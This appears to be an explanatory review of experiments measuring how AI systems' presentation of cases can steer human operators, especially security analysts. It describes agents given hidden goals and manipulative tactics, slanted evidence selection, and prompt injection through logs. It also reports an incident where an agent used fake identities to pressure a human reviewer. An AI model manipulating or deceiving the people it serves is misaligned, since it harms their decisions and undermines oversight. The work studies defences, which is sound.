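# Measuring whether AI systems manipulate the attention and trust of human operators

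## The operator, the AI and the adversary

Many AI systems gather evidence, arrange it and suggest an answer, but leave the decision to an operator, such as a doctor, a bank employee or an on-call engineer. The operator receives the AI's output and is responsible for the decision. Research on operator manipulation studies the risk that the way the system presents a case can lead the operator to attend to or trust the wrong things. Experiments in this area combine two older lines of research, the psychology of trust in machines and the security of AI models against attacks.

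### The decision loop

In a security operations centre, for example, a team watches an organisation's networks for signs of a break-in. Detection software raises alerts all day, most of which turn out to be harmless, and a first-line analyst closes or escalates each one. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out that the two possible mistakes have different consequences. A closed alert may get no further review, so an analyst who closes an alert about a real attack lets the attack continue, while an analyst who escalates a harmless alert uses up colleagues' time.

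AI increasingly does the work that comes before this choice. Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, define alert screening as filtering, prioritising, correlating and contextualising alerts "for analyst attention". Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe one such system. Two of the researchers took jobs as analysts in a large university's security operations centre, and over about fourteen months the team built an assistant on a large language model. For a typical ticket, the assistant checks whether an outside address has a bad reputation, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, traces that machine to a device and a person, and drafts a report. The analyst reads the draft, can question the assistant or give it more context, and closes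 the ticket. Because the assistant's tools can only read data, it can affect the university's security only through the analyst.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, write this kind of arrangement as a chain:

x → AI model → (ŷ, e) → H → y_h

Here x is the input, ŷ is the AI's answer, e is the accompanying explanation, H is the human and y_h is the human's final decision. For the analyst, x is the alert with its logs, ŷ might be "harmless, close it", e is the drafted report, and y_h is what the analyst does with the ticket. The decision loop is this chain repeated over many cases. Sometimes the analyst learns how a case turned out, which can raise or lower their trust in the assistant before the next alert.

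Presentation, in the wider sense, is everything about how the system shows a case: which evidence it selects, the order, the highlighting, the wording, the explanation and the stated confidence. In a ranked queue, it also affects which cases the analyst opens before the shift ends. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, a 2026 paper on confidence signals in alert triage, concludes from earlier studies that analysts respond to how alerts and confidence signals are presented as well as to the model's accuracy. It adds that few experiments have tested how such signals change escalation decisions.

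Suppose that a laptop has contacted an unfamiliar address. The assistant's report could open with the observation that the traffic looks like a software update, and leave the address's bad reputation for the second page. It could just as well open with the reputation. The facts and the recommendation are the same in both versions. If analysts close the ticket more often when the software update comes first, the difference is a steering effect, which means a change in the operator's attention, trust or decision that comes from changing the presentation while the case stays the same. With e₁ for the report that opens with the update and e₂ for the report that opens with the reputation, the effect on decisions is

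P(y_h = close | x, ŷ, e₁) − P(y_h = close | x, ŷ, e₂).

Attention is what the operator looks at or opens, in what order and for how long. Trust is the operator's attitude towards the AI, and researchers usually measure it by asking. Reliance is what the operator does with the AI's advice, so it has to be measured from behaviour. An operator can rely on an AI without trusting it. For example, an analyst may distrust the assistant and still paste its conclusion into the ticket at the end of a long shift. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts reused the assistant's output in the closing report in more than 90% of cases, which shows reliance but not whether the reused conclusions were right. Over-reliance is accepting advice that is wrong. Much of it comes from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and neglect the evidence against it.

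How much the operator is able to do also matters. A passive checkpoint is a human role limited to approving or rejecting what the AI puts forward. The university's analysts were active operators, who could look at the underlying evidence, redirect the investigation, carry on by hand or ignore the assistant. A presentation that misleads someone at a passive checkpoint might fail against a person who can open the logs.

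### Where adversarial influence can come from

A presentation is adversarial if a person or system chose it to move the operator towards a goal that is not the operator's own. The most obvious adversary is an outsider who gains control of the explanation channel. In Fan and colleagues' definition, this attacker cannot change the input x, the answer ŷ or the options on the screen, only how the explanation e argues for a wrong answer. They list several methods of attack: prompts that draw out persuasive but misleading explanations, malicious training of the model, and software that rewrites the text between the model and the screen. In one of their scenarios, a financial assistant runs in a web page, and the intermediate software can alter the explanation without access to the model's calculations. In an alert queue, an intruder can also write text that ends up in the logs. An assistant that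 reads the logs may treat that text as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection.

The company that supplies or runs the system may also have reasons to slant how the system presents information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many companies have begun to place sponsored content in AI chats. Other incentives can be much harder to see than an advertisement. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that nudges a person to stand up. The nudge may serve the person if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative if the agent gives it mainly to meet an insurer's compliance rules. In a security centre, a vendor whose contract rewards closing many tickets would profit from reports that make closing them feel safe.

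Training on human feedback may reward a model for manipulating the people who rate it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives. Evidence from outside the laboratory is limited, but in July 2026 an AI agent in a cyber test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used fake identities to press a human reviewer to approve malicious code. No one had instructed the agent to deceive, and the reviewer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) cautions that the test conditions were unusually permissive and that the agent may partly have taken the situation for fiction.

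These sources can overlap, because an outsider who tampers with training may give the model its hidden objective. A misleading report should have the same effect on an analyst who does not know its origin, whatever its source, so an experimenter measuring the steering effect can play the adversary and still learn something about all of the sources. The source does matter for how much of the presentation an adversary can control, and for what anyone could do about the steering.

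### Guidance, persuasion and manipulation

Suppose the assistant marks the bad reputation result in yellow, and analysts escalate the ticket more often. The highlight has steered them, as it was meant to. A display that had no effect on where operators looked would be useless to them. Banstola and colleagues added screenshots of each lookup to their assistant and revised the layout of its reports. Nobody would call these changes manipulation, and they attribute a much higher adoption rate to the easier verification that resulted. Their study was observational, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the direction is plausible.

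Other experiments found the same thing with larger effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists one in which conversations with an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points among 2,190 participants, an effect still present two months later. In another, with 108 participants, half an hour with an AI that worked to cause errors raised the error rate by 40 points. A reader has to know which beliefs and answers were correct, and not just how large the effects were, to call the first arguably beneficial (as the report does) and the second sabotage.

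In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, and divide it by process. Rational persuasion has transparent goals and offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, so it succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that intentionally causes a false belief. Coercion is separate because it removes options, as is nudging, which changes how options are laid out.

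Helpful guidance is hard to place in this scheme. A yellow highlight gives no reason, and it catches the eye before the operator deliberates. It is still guidance because it points to something that matters for the operator's own task, and the operator can then examine that thing and disagree. So "bypassing judgement" is better read as depending on the operator not examining the influence properly, rather than simply as working quickly or without argument.

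Researchers also disagree about how much secrecy manipulation requires. The International AI Safety Report defines manipulation by the target's lack of full awareness or understanding, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* describes it as covertly undermining a decision. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a slightly looser definition, in which manipulation often works covertly and may either obscure the influencer's intentions or use emotional and cognitive weaknesses to avoid scrutiny. An experimenter who defines manipulation by awareness will ask operators whether they noticed the influence, while one who defines it by scrutiny will test how operators respond when they have the full evidence and time to read it.

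A test of manipulation therefore needs two things besides evidence that the operator was steered. The first is a standard for judging the outcome. In alert triage, this can be a known correct answer. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* builds its test cases from recorded network data in which the attacks are already marked. Many decisions, such as how to invest savings, have no correct answer, so the experimenter has to compare the decision with a known interest of the operator. Akbulut and colleagues count an outcome as harmful only if the person's belief or behaviour changed and the change went against that person's self-interest. Because doing participants real harm would be unethical, they use low-level stand-ins for it.

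The other addition is evidence about the process, which is harder to get. Operators' reports of what they noticed are a start. In an experiment that the International AI Safety Report lists, 1,506 participants wrote about social media with biased AI suggestions; their beliefs moved by 13 points, and fewer than 30% detected the bias. But people rarely notice good layout either, so being unaware of an influence does not show that it is manipulative. A stronger sign of manipulation is that the effect disappears once operators can check the evidence, or that a style of presentation raises acceptance of wrong answers as much as of right ones, because that kind of influence does not depend on the merits of the case. Without such evidence, it is safer to claim less. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because participants may have responded to legitimate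 cues as well as manipulative ones.

### Why a test of the model alone is not enough

Checking only the AI's answers for errors and its text for manipulative phrases would be far cheaper than studying the operator too. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, argue that security research has mostly left people out. They started with 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025 on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail, and used keywords about people to narrow the list to 5,719. They then compared the abstracts with descriptions of six human-related topics, checked the matches by hand, and found nine papers that dealt seriously with those topics. The count covers only one branch of security research, and filtering by abstract will miss some papers. Psychologists and interface researchers have also studied reliance on automation for decades. Still, nine is very few for a field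 concerned with systems that people use.

Their main argument is that an attack that fools the AI is "only halfway successful" until the wrong answer becomes the final decision, because people watch the AI, step in and correct it. In the simplified version of their model, the AI's answer becomes the decision when the operator's reliance score is above a threshold, and the operator's own answer does when it is below. If an assistant wrongly recommends closing ten alerts in a hundred, an analyst who catches nine of those errors lets one attack through and an analyst who accepts everything lets through ten, even though a test of the assistant alone gives the same score in both cases.

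An operator's reliance on the AI also changes over time. Fan and colleagues argue that it depends on the AI's performance so far, the operator's self-confidence, the risk and complexity of the task, and the time available. The result of each case affects how closely the operator checks the next one. After a run of good advice, the operator may check less closely. A few conspicuous errors can make the operator stop relying on the AI altogether, and the adversary can then no longer use it to influence their decisions. For this reason, more attacks did not reliably do more damage in the researchers' simulation. The simulation used rules and numbers that they chose and had no human subjects, so its result illustrates the argument but does not confirm it.

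The simulation assumes that an attack can change the AI's output but cannot mislead the operator's own judgement. This assumption matters here because an adversarial presentation can mislead that judgement even when every sentence in the report is true. An accuracy check would pass the report that puts the bad reputation on page two. Fan and colleagues' later work on explanations examines this possibility in an experiment with about 200 people.

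Searching the AI's text for manipulative cues does not solve the problem either. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and found that the frequency of such cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. They call manipulation "dyadic", meaning that its success depends on both parties, and they doubt that simulated users can replace human participants. They still see a use for testing the model alone, because they consider an attempt to manipulate wrong even if it fails, and developers can look for attempts before they release a model. Finding out whether an attempt would influence an analyst with forty alerts still to read requires a test with real analysts.

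## Comparisons that isolate the effect of presentation

Experimenters measure a steering effect by randomly assigning operators to presentations and comparing the groups' decisions. They can't measure it directly in one operator, because an analyst who has read the report that opens with the software update already knows the case before reading the one that opens with the bad reputation. Random assignment makes skill, caution and tiredness about equal across the groups on average. If the groups' decisions then differ by more than chance would produce, the presentation is the likely cause.

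Records of ordinary work are a poor substitute for comparisons that change only the presentation. If the assistant tends to put the bad reputation first when an alert is dangerous, analysts will escalate those alerts more often even if the order has no effect on their decisions.

### Building the crossed design

Suppose an assistant writes a slanted report that wrongly recommends closing a set of dangerous alerts, and 60% of analysts close them (the numbers in this example are invented). The alerts may be hard to judge even without the report, so the experimenter needs a baseline group that works from the same logs without AI. If 30% of the baseline group close the alerts, the assistant has added 30 percentage points to the error rate.

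Those 30 points combine the effect of the advice with the effect of the slant. To separate them, the experimenter gives another group the same recommendation presented neutrally, for example with the evidence in chronological order and no highlighting. If 40% of this group close the alerts, the wrong advice accounts for 10 points and the slant for the other 20.

The experimenter then repeats both presentations with correct advice, so the assistant recommends escalating the same alerts. The slanted report uses the same techniques to argue for the right answer. The table gives the share of analysts who choose the answer the assistant recommends or, in the baseline group, reach that answer on their own.

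| | No AI | Neutral presentation | Slanted presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice (close) | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| Correct advice (escalate) | 70% | 85% | 92% |

The steering effect is 20 points when the advice is wrong and 7 points when it is correct, so the slant has made analysts more willing to accept both kinds. Part of the gap between the two effects may be a ceiling effect, because acceptance of correct advice could rise by only 15 points. Signal detection measures are better than raw percentages at separating willingness to accept advice from the ability to tell good advice from bad.

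An experimenter who tested only correct advice would see acceptance rise from 85% to 92% and might adopt the slanted report as an improvement. If the experimenter tested only wrong advice, a report covered in warnings would score well if it made analysts reject everything. Without the neutral presentation, the experimenter would attribute all 30 points to the slant. The baseline group is needed to show whether analysts would do better without the assistant. The same cells can also be run once with a passive checkpoint and once with active operators.

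Researchers often change correctness and presentation together. In their experiment on explanations, Fan and colleagues compare a correct answer that has a valid explanation with a wrong answer that the AI justifies using the same template, so the two texts look similar. But if trust differs between the conditions, the cause could be the answer or the argument for it, because no group sees a misleading argument for a correct answer or a plain presentation of a wrong one. The experiment also varies the reasoning, evidence, style and layout of the explanations. Comparing different explanations of the same wrong answer does isolate the effect of framing.

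### Pushing operators in both directions

A neutral presentation is harder to write than it sounds. Something has to come first in the report, and chronological order favours whichever evidence happened to arrive early. The reversed-direction design gets round this problem by doing without a neutral presentation. The experimenter pushes a random half of the operators towards option A and the other half towards option B, and compares how often each half chooses A. If 64% choose A when pushed towards A and 38% choose A when pushed towards B, the steering effect is

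P(A | pushed to A) − P(A | pushed to B) = 0.64 − 0.38 = 0.26,

or 26 points. The experimenter does not need to know which option is correct, or how popular A would have been anyway. If the presentation had no effect, the same share of operators would choose A in both halves and the difference would be zero, whether that share was 10% or 90%.

The 26 points are the difference between groups pushed in opposite directions, so they are not comparable with the effect of a single push against a neutral presentation. They also do not show how much each push contributed. If 51% of operators would have chosen A with no push, each push shifted that share by 13 points. If 62% would have, the push towards A raised it by 2 points and the push towards B lowered it by 24. This matters to a security team if B means closing the alert, and the team would need a neutral or no-AI group to measure each effect.

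The recommendation also has to be the same in both halves or absent from both. Otherwise the 26 points include the ordinary effect of giving the two halves different advice. In the alert example, both halves would get the same logs and verdict, and only the order of the evidence would differ.

### Many decisions from few operators

Experimenters usually ask each operator to judge many cases, because operators are expensive to recruit. Suppose 200 operators each judge 40 cases, and each operator sees only one of the two conditions. The resulting 8,000 decisions are not independent. An operator who is inclined to close alerts will close many of the 40, so the fortieth decision adds less information than the first.

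The usual measure of this similarity is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in decisions that lies between operators. It is 0 if two decisions by one operator are no more alike than decisions by two different operators, and 1 if each operator always decides the same way. With m decisions per operator, the variance of the result is larger than it would be with independent decisions by a factor known as the design effect:

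1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 39 × 0.2 = 8.8, for m = 40 and ρ = 0.2.

Dividing 8,000 by 8.8 gives about 909, so the experiment carries as much information as 909 decisions, each by a different person. Ignoring the clustering would give the 26-point effect a 95% confidence interval of about 24 to 28 points, when the correct interval is about 20 to 32.

More cases per operator would hardly help. Doubling the cases per operator to 80 raises the equivalent number of decisions from 909 to only 952, while doubling the number of operators raises it to 1,818. The experimenter could instead show each operator both presentations, on different cases. Each operator's general inclination would then largely cancel out of the comparison, but reading slanted reports might change how the operator reads later neutral ones.

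### When no difference appears

With so little information per operator, an experiment can easily miss a real effect. Researchers then tend to report "no significant difference" and treat the two presentations as equal, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes as a common mistake. A non-significant result means only that the data do not rule out zero, and they may not rule out a large effect either. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* gives the example of a result with p = 0.12 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.35. This result is inconclusive because the interval includes effects that could matter in practice.

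Ordinary statistical tests cannot show that a difference is exactly zero. An equivalence test, as *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains, instead checks whether any difference is too small to matter. In the procedure that Lakens describes, the experimenter first chooses the smallest effect worth caring about, say 5 points, and then runs two tests. One is used to reject a true difference of −5 or lower, and the other to reject a true difference of +5 or higher. If both succeed, the experimenter can claim that the difference lies between those limits. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5.

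Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. If about half of the 200 operators in the example choose A, the 90% interval extends about 5.5 points on either side of the result, so even an observed difference of zero would not establish equivalence within 5 points.

### A hidden goal, with and without tactics

Clustering and equivalence both affect how to interpret the randomised trial in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Its 233 participants each worked through three hypothetical scenarios, either about purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a tracker with a low price but an expensive subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns and rated the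 options again.

All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The neutral agent was instructed to benefit the user. Another agent had a hidden goal of promoting one harmful option, and a strategy-enhanced version had the same goal plus a list of eleven psychological tactics, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency. The table shows how often participants' preferences shifted.

| Share of decisions | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal plus tactics |
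|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: harmful shift | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: beneficial shift | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: harmful shift | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: beneficial shift | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful shifts in purchases, 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the hidden-goal agent, which would reduce the gap from 33 points to 26.5. Harmful shifts also include moves from one harmful option to another, so not all of these participants started with the good option.

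The gap measures the effect of giving an agent a hidden goal, which is large, but it does not isolate the effect of presentation. The neutral agent was a useful adviser, so participants who got a manipulative agent lost its help as well as receiving bad advice. Without a group that had no AI, these two effects can't be separated. The manipulative agents also promoted a different option from the one the neutral agent should have favoured, so the comparison changes both the advice and its presentation.

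This conclusion holds even though the pairwise tests treat the 699 decisions as independent, when each person made three. In the worst case, where each person's decisions are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), the test statistic for harmful purchases would fall from 5.09 to about 2.9, still above the usual threshold of 1.96. Sabour and colleagues also fitted a model that allows for repeated decisions by the same person and found clear effects of both manipulative agents.

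The comparison between the two manipulative agents comes closer to isolating presentation, because both had the same goal and only one had the list of tactics. Sabour and colleagues report P = 1.00 for this comparison and conclude that a simple hidden goal can be as effective as established psychological tactics. That P-value comes from a correction for multiple tests, which multiplies each P-value by the number of tests and caps the result at 1, so it does not mean there is a 100% probability that the agents were equally effective. For purchases, the difference in harmful shifts was 1.8 points, with a 95% interval of about −11 to +14 even if every decision is treated as independent.

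The ratings also suggest that the tactics may have had an effect. Compared with the neutral agent, the agent with tactics raised ratings of the promoted purchase by 0.68 standard deviations, and the agent without them raised ratings by 0.48. For emotional problems, the agent with tactics had the smaller effect, 0.34 compared with 0.56. The trial shows that an agent can do harm without a list of tactics, but it is too small to show that the list makes no difference.

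### Google DeepMind's nine studies

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues makes a similar comparison with far more people. It had 3,590 participants in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. Each took part in one of three domains, which were public policy, finance and health. They gave an opinion on a topic on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about it, and then gave their opinion again. The topics included live facial recognition by the police, a choice between a stable fund and a risky one, and a choice between two invented food supplements.

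The study randomly assigned participants to one of three ways of learning about the topic. About a third had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics (explicit steering). Another third talked to the same model when it had a covert goal but no instructions to manipulate, and was told not to deceive or invent misinformation (non-explicit steering). The remaining third turned over cards with written information and used no AI. The cards also presented only one side of the topic, so the study has no neutral presentation.

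Akbulut and colleagues measured belief change in two ways. Participants who started neutral or already on the promoted side counted as strengthened if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Participants who started on the opposite side counted as flipped if they crossed the midpoint. Afterwards, all participants could take two actions. One cost no money, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and the other put part of their bonus payment at stake. The percentages below are calculated from the study's counts.

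| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
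| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The study reports these effects as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who had it divided by the share who did not, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. Compared with the cards, explicit steering had an odds ratio for strengthened beliefs of 4.76 in finance (95% interval 3.65 to 6.21), 1.46 in policy (1.17 to 1.81) and 1.04 in health (0.82 to 1.32). For flipped beliefs, the ratios were 3.44, 2.10 and 1.42, respectively. The ratio of 4.76 comes from shares of 49% and 17%, so about three times as many people strengthened their beliefs under explicit steering, not nearly five times as many.

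Actions changed less than beliefs. Both AI conditions led to significantly more petition signatures in policy and more investment of the bonus in finance, but the differences in donations, requests for advisers and purchases of supplements were not significant. Investing the bonus is an ambiguous sign of steering because participants invested in whatever portfolio they had settled on, so someone who had rejected the AI's advice could still invest.

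In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the work, King (2026) reports that the AI was least effective on health. That is true relative to the cards, but the cards were unusually persuasive in that domain. They strengthened beliefs in 58% of eligible participants, compared with 17% in finance, perhaps because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements. With explicit steering, the share of strengthened beliefs was higher in health (59%) than in finance (49%). Akbulut and colleagues also suggest that the model's safety training on health may have made it less engaging, and participants rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable in that domain. Without a neutral condition, it is hard to say how much of the difference between domains comes from the AI and how much from the cards.

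A better comparison may already be possible. The cards presented arguments for a randomly chosen side, and the models also argued for either side, so an analyst could compare the final opinions of people pushed in opposite directions. This would measure the steering effect of the cards and of each version of the model separately. Google DeepMind has also released the materials for running the experiments, so another team could add a neutral group.

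Results from India differed significantly from those of the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The UK and the US differed from each other less often. The study's text reports nine non-significant comparisons out of 14, although its results table shows seven out of 12. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action in policy and health, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. But these tests pool the AI conditions with the cards, so they show that people in the three countries changed their minds and acted at different rates, not that the AI steered one population more than another. To show that, the researchers would have to compare the difference between the AI and the cards across countries.

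### Manipulative tactics and success

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish how often a model uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) from how often people change their beliefs or behaviour (its efficacy). They used another language model to check the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and social pressure. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses with explicit steering and 8.8% with non-explicit steering.

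The explicitly steered model used these tactics more than three times as often as the non-explicit version, but it was not significantly more successful in the policy domain, where it flipped 49% of opposing beliefs compared with 46%. The extra tactics may still have had a modest effect that the study could not detect, because a 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 points in favour of the non-explicit version to about 10 points in favour of the explicit one.

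Participants changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in conversations where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the participant. No tactic was significantly associated with behaviour. These findings are only correlations, because the experimenters did not randomise the tactics. A model might appeal to fear because a participant is already resisting, which would make the appeal look counterproductive even if it helped.

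Errors in the counting could also hide a real relation. The judge was right on 94.8% of clear examples but only 57.3% of difficult ones. On a small sample of difficult cases, its agreement with experts was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Using simulated participants would not have solved the problem, because the share of responses with tactics rose to 64.5% with explicit steering and 22.3% with non-explicit steering, roughly double the rates with real people.

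In the other domains, the instruction to manipulate sometimes made a difference. Explicit steering strengthened more beliefs than non-explicit steering in finance (49% vs. 42%) and health (59% vs. 50%), and it also flipped more beliefs in health (55% vs. 41%). The researchers validated the judge only on policy conversations and did not count tactics in finance or health, so it is unclear whether the tactics caused these gains or the longer instructions simply made the model argue better.

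## What is varied: verdicts, explanations, highlights and selected evidence

In a free conversation, an AI's arguments, tone, order and length all change together, so researchers can rarely tell which of them changed someone's mind. When an AI presents a case on a screen, the experimenter can change one part and leave the rest alone. In the example of the laptop that contacted an unfamiliar address, six parts of the report can vary while the logs and the right answer stay fixed.

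| What varies | A neutral version | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | No verdict, or the same one in every group | The evidence and its layout |
| Stated confidence | The AI's measured accuracy on similar cases, or no figure | The verdict and how often the AI is actually right |
| Explanation | A plain account of the evidence for the verdict | The verdict, the facts cited, the length and the reading difficulty |
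| Highlighting | The same text without marks, or with marks in random places | Every word and its position |
| Order | A new random order for each operator | The items, their wording and how much shows without scrolling |
| Selected evidence | Every item, or a selection by a rule fixed in advance | The number and length of the items, and the verdict |

### Changing one part at a time

If the verdict changes from "close" to "escalate", the explanation has to change too, so experiments on explanations keep the verdict fixed. Keeping it fixed takes some care when a language model writes both. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o predict from a short profile whether a person earned more than a certain income, or whether a student would pass a course. They asked for the explanation in a neutral,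 persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The predictions differed between styles for two of 58 income profiles and three of 58 student profiles, so the researchers used only profiles on which all the predictions agreed. They also checked that the explanations were similar in length and reading difficulty. A fourth group saw the prediction alone, because an explanation in any style might raise acceptance.

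To vary stated confidence, the experimenter can show two groups the same verdict on the same case, with 60% confidence for one group and 90% for the other. If the two figures come from different cases, the cases may also differ in difficulty. The natural neutral figure is a calibrated one, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the verdicts given with 70% confidence are right.

Highlighting is the easiest part to isolate. *HoT* (2025), a study of language-model answers that mark the facts they rely on, made its comparison texts by removing the marks from the same answers. Participants judged whether each answer was right, and the researchers scored their judgments of right and wrong answers separately, as in the crossed design. In an earlier experiment that the study cites, good highlights saved readers time and effort, while poor ones made them less accurate. Text with randomly chosen sentences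 highlighted is sometimes a better control than unmarked text, because highlighting draws the eye wherever it is. Comparing against random highlights shows how much the choice of sentence adds.

Randomising the order gives every item the same chance of coming first, so no item has an advantage on average, but each operator still sees one particular order. Moving the bad reputation to page two changes both its position and its visibility. The experimenter can separate these two effects by fitting all the items on one screen.

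### Evidence with and without the AI's verdict

The most detailed comparison of these parts is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of which parts of an AI's output help people check facts. Participants judged whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate, and they could search the web. The assistant, a version of Gemini trained for the task, split each sentence into claims, searched for evidence, picked out quotations, reasoned from them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the assistant's confidence.

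The main results concern 280 hard sentences, for which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower and its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time. The researchers divided participants into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection from the assistant's output. The table gives the accuracy of three groups. The 45% figure is calculated from the others in its row.

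| Shown to participants | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(A chart caption in the study gives 69.3% for the unassisted group, but the split figures fit 67.3%.)

Evidence alone raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right, with no detected loss when it was wrong. However, if the standard error was similar to those the study reports for other groups, a loss of about 5 points would still be consistent with the data. The fuller output raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right but lowered it by about 16 points when the AI was wrong. Participants over-relied on this output even though the screen warned them in several places that it could mislead them.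 Those who also saw the assistant's low confidence figure still over-relied on it. In a separate round, a bonus for accuracy did not eliminate the over-reliance.

Showing people the verdict alone did not significantly lower their accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong, but showing it with a confidence figure did. Another group saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. This had no detectable benefit or harm, perhaps because the group had twice as much text as any other and people stopped reading.

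These results come from cases where the AI was weak. If the accuracy figures in the table stayed the same, the fuller output would beat evidence alone once the AI was right on more than about 74% of cases. Jain and colleagues found that some other forms of assistance beat evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident. The benefit also depended on the participants' skill. In a later round with more practised people, unassisted accuracy on the hard sentences reached 74.1%. Evidence alone no longer made a detectable difference, and the full output with a confidence figure lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

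### Evidence chosen to mislead

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) looked at what people do when they can open the evidence with one click. Their 208 participants each assessed eight claims. For each claim, they saw an AI's verdict of true or false and a certainty figure, could open two documents, and then chose between using the verdict and doing more research. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, and another got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. Instead of an explanation, the third group got a single sentence that repeated the verdict and the certainty figure. This control keeps the layout the same, but not the amount of text.

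Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no detectable difference. Participants used wrong verdicts 39% of the time with verdict explanations, 32% with uncertainty explanations and 36% with neither. But explanations seemed to replace some of the reading. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations.

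Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence let people judge the AI's output well. This is plausible, but every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. Participants used 63% of high-certainty verdicts and 47% of low-certainty ones, but the two kinds of verdict were about different claims, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of stated confidence either.

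The researchers also warn that evidence picked selectively or taken out of context could be highly persuasive. Participants often noticed when an explanation did not match the documents, but they had only two documents to check, and mismatches would be harder to spot in longer or more complex ones. Participants also did not see the names of the sources, and some took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable, which an adversary could exploit without stating anything false.

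Checking an explanation against the documents works only if the documents give a fair picture. If an adversary also picks the documents, even a careful reader will find that the explanation agrees with them. Neither experiment provides much information about adversarial evidence. Jain and colleagues' assistant selected verbatim quotations to find the right answer. As the researchers acknowledge, when its verdict was wrong, the quotations may still have been sound and the error may have come later, in the reasoning. The 64.0% in the table therefore does not measure accuracy with misleading evidence. Participants could also search the web for whatever the assistant had missed.

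A direct test would vary which findings the AI shows and leave out its verdict. Suppose the logs contain ten relevant findings, of which six point to an attack and four to a software update. A representative list of five would have three pointing to an attack and two to an update, while a slanted list would have one and four. Both lists are accurate, equally long and free of argument. If analysts close the alert more often after reading the slanted list, the selection has steered them. Checking every listed item would not protect them, because each one is accurate.

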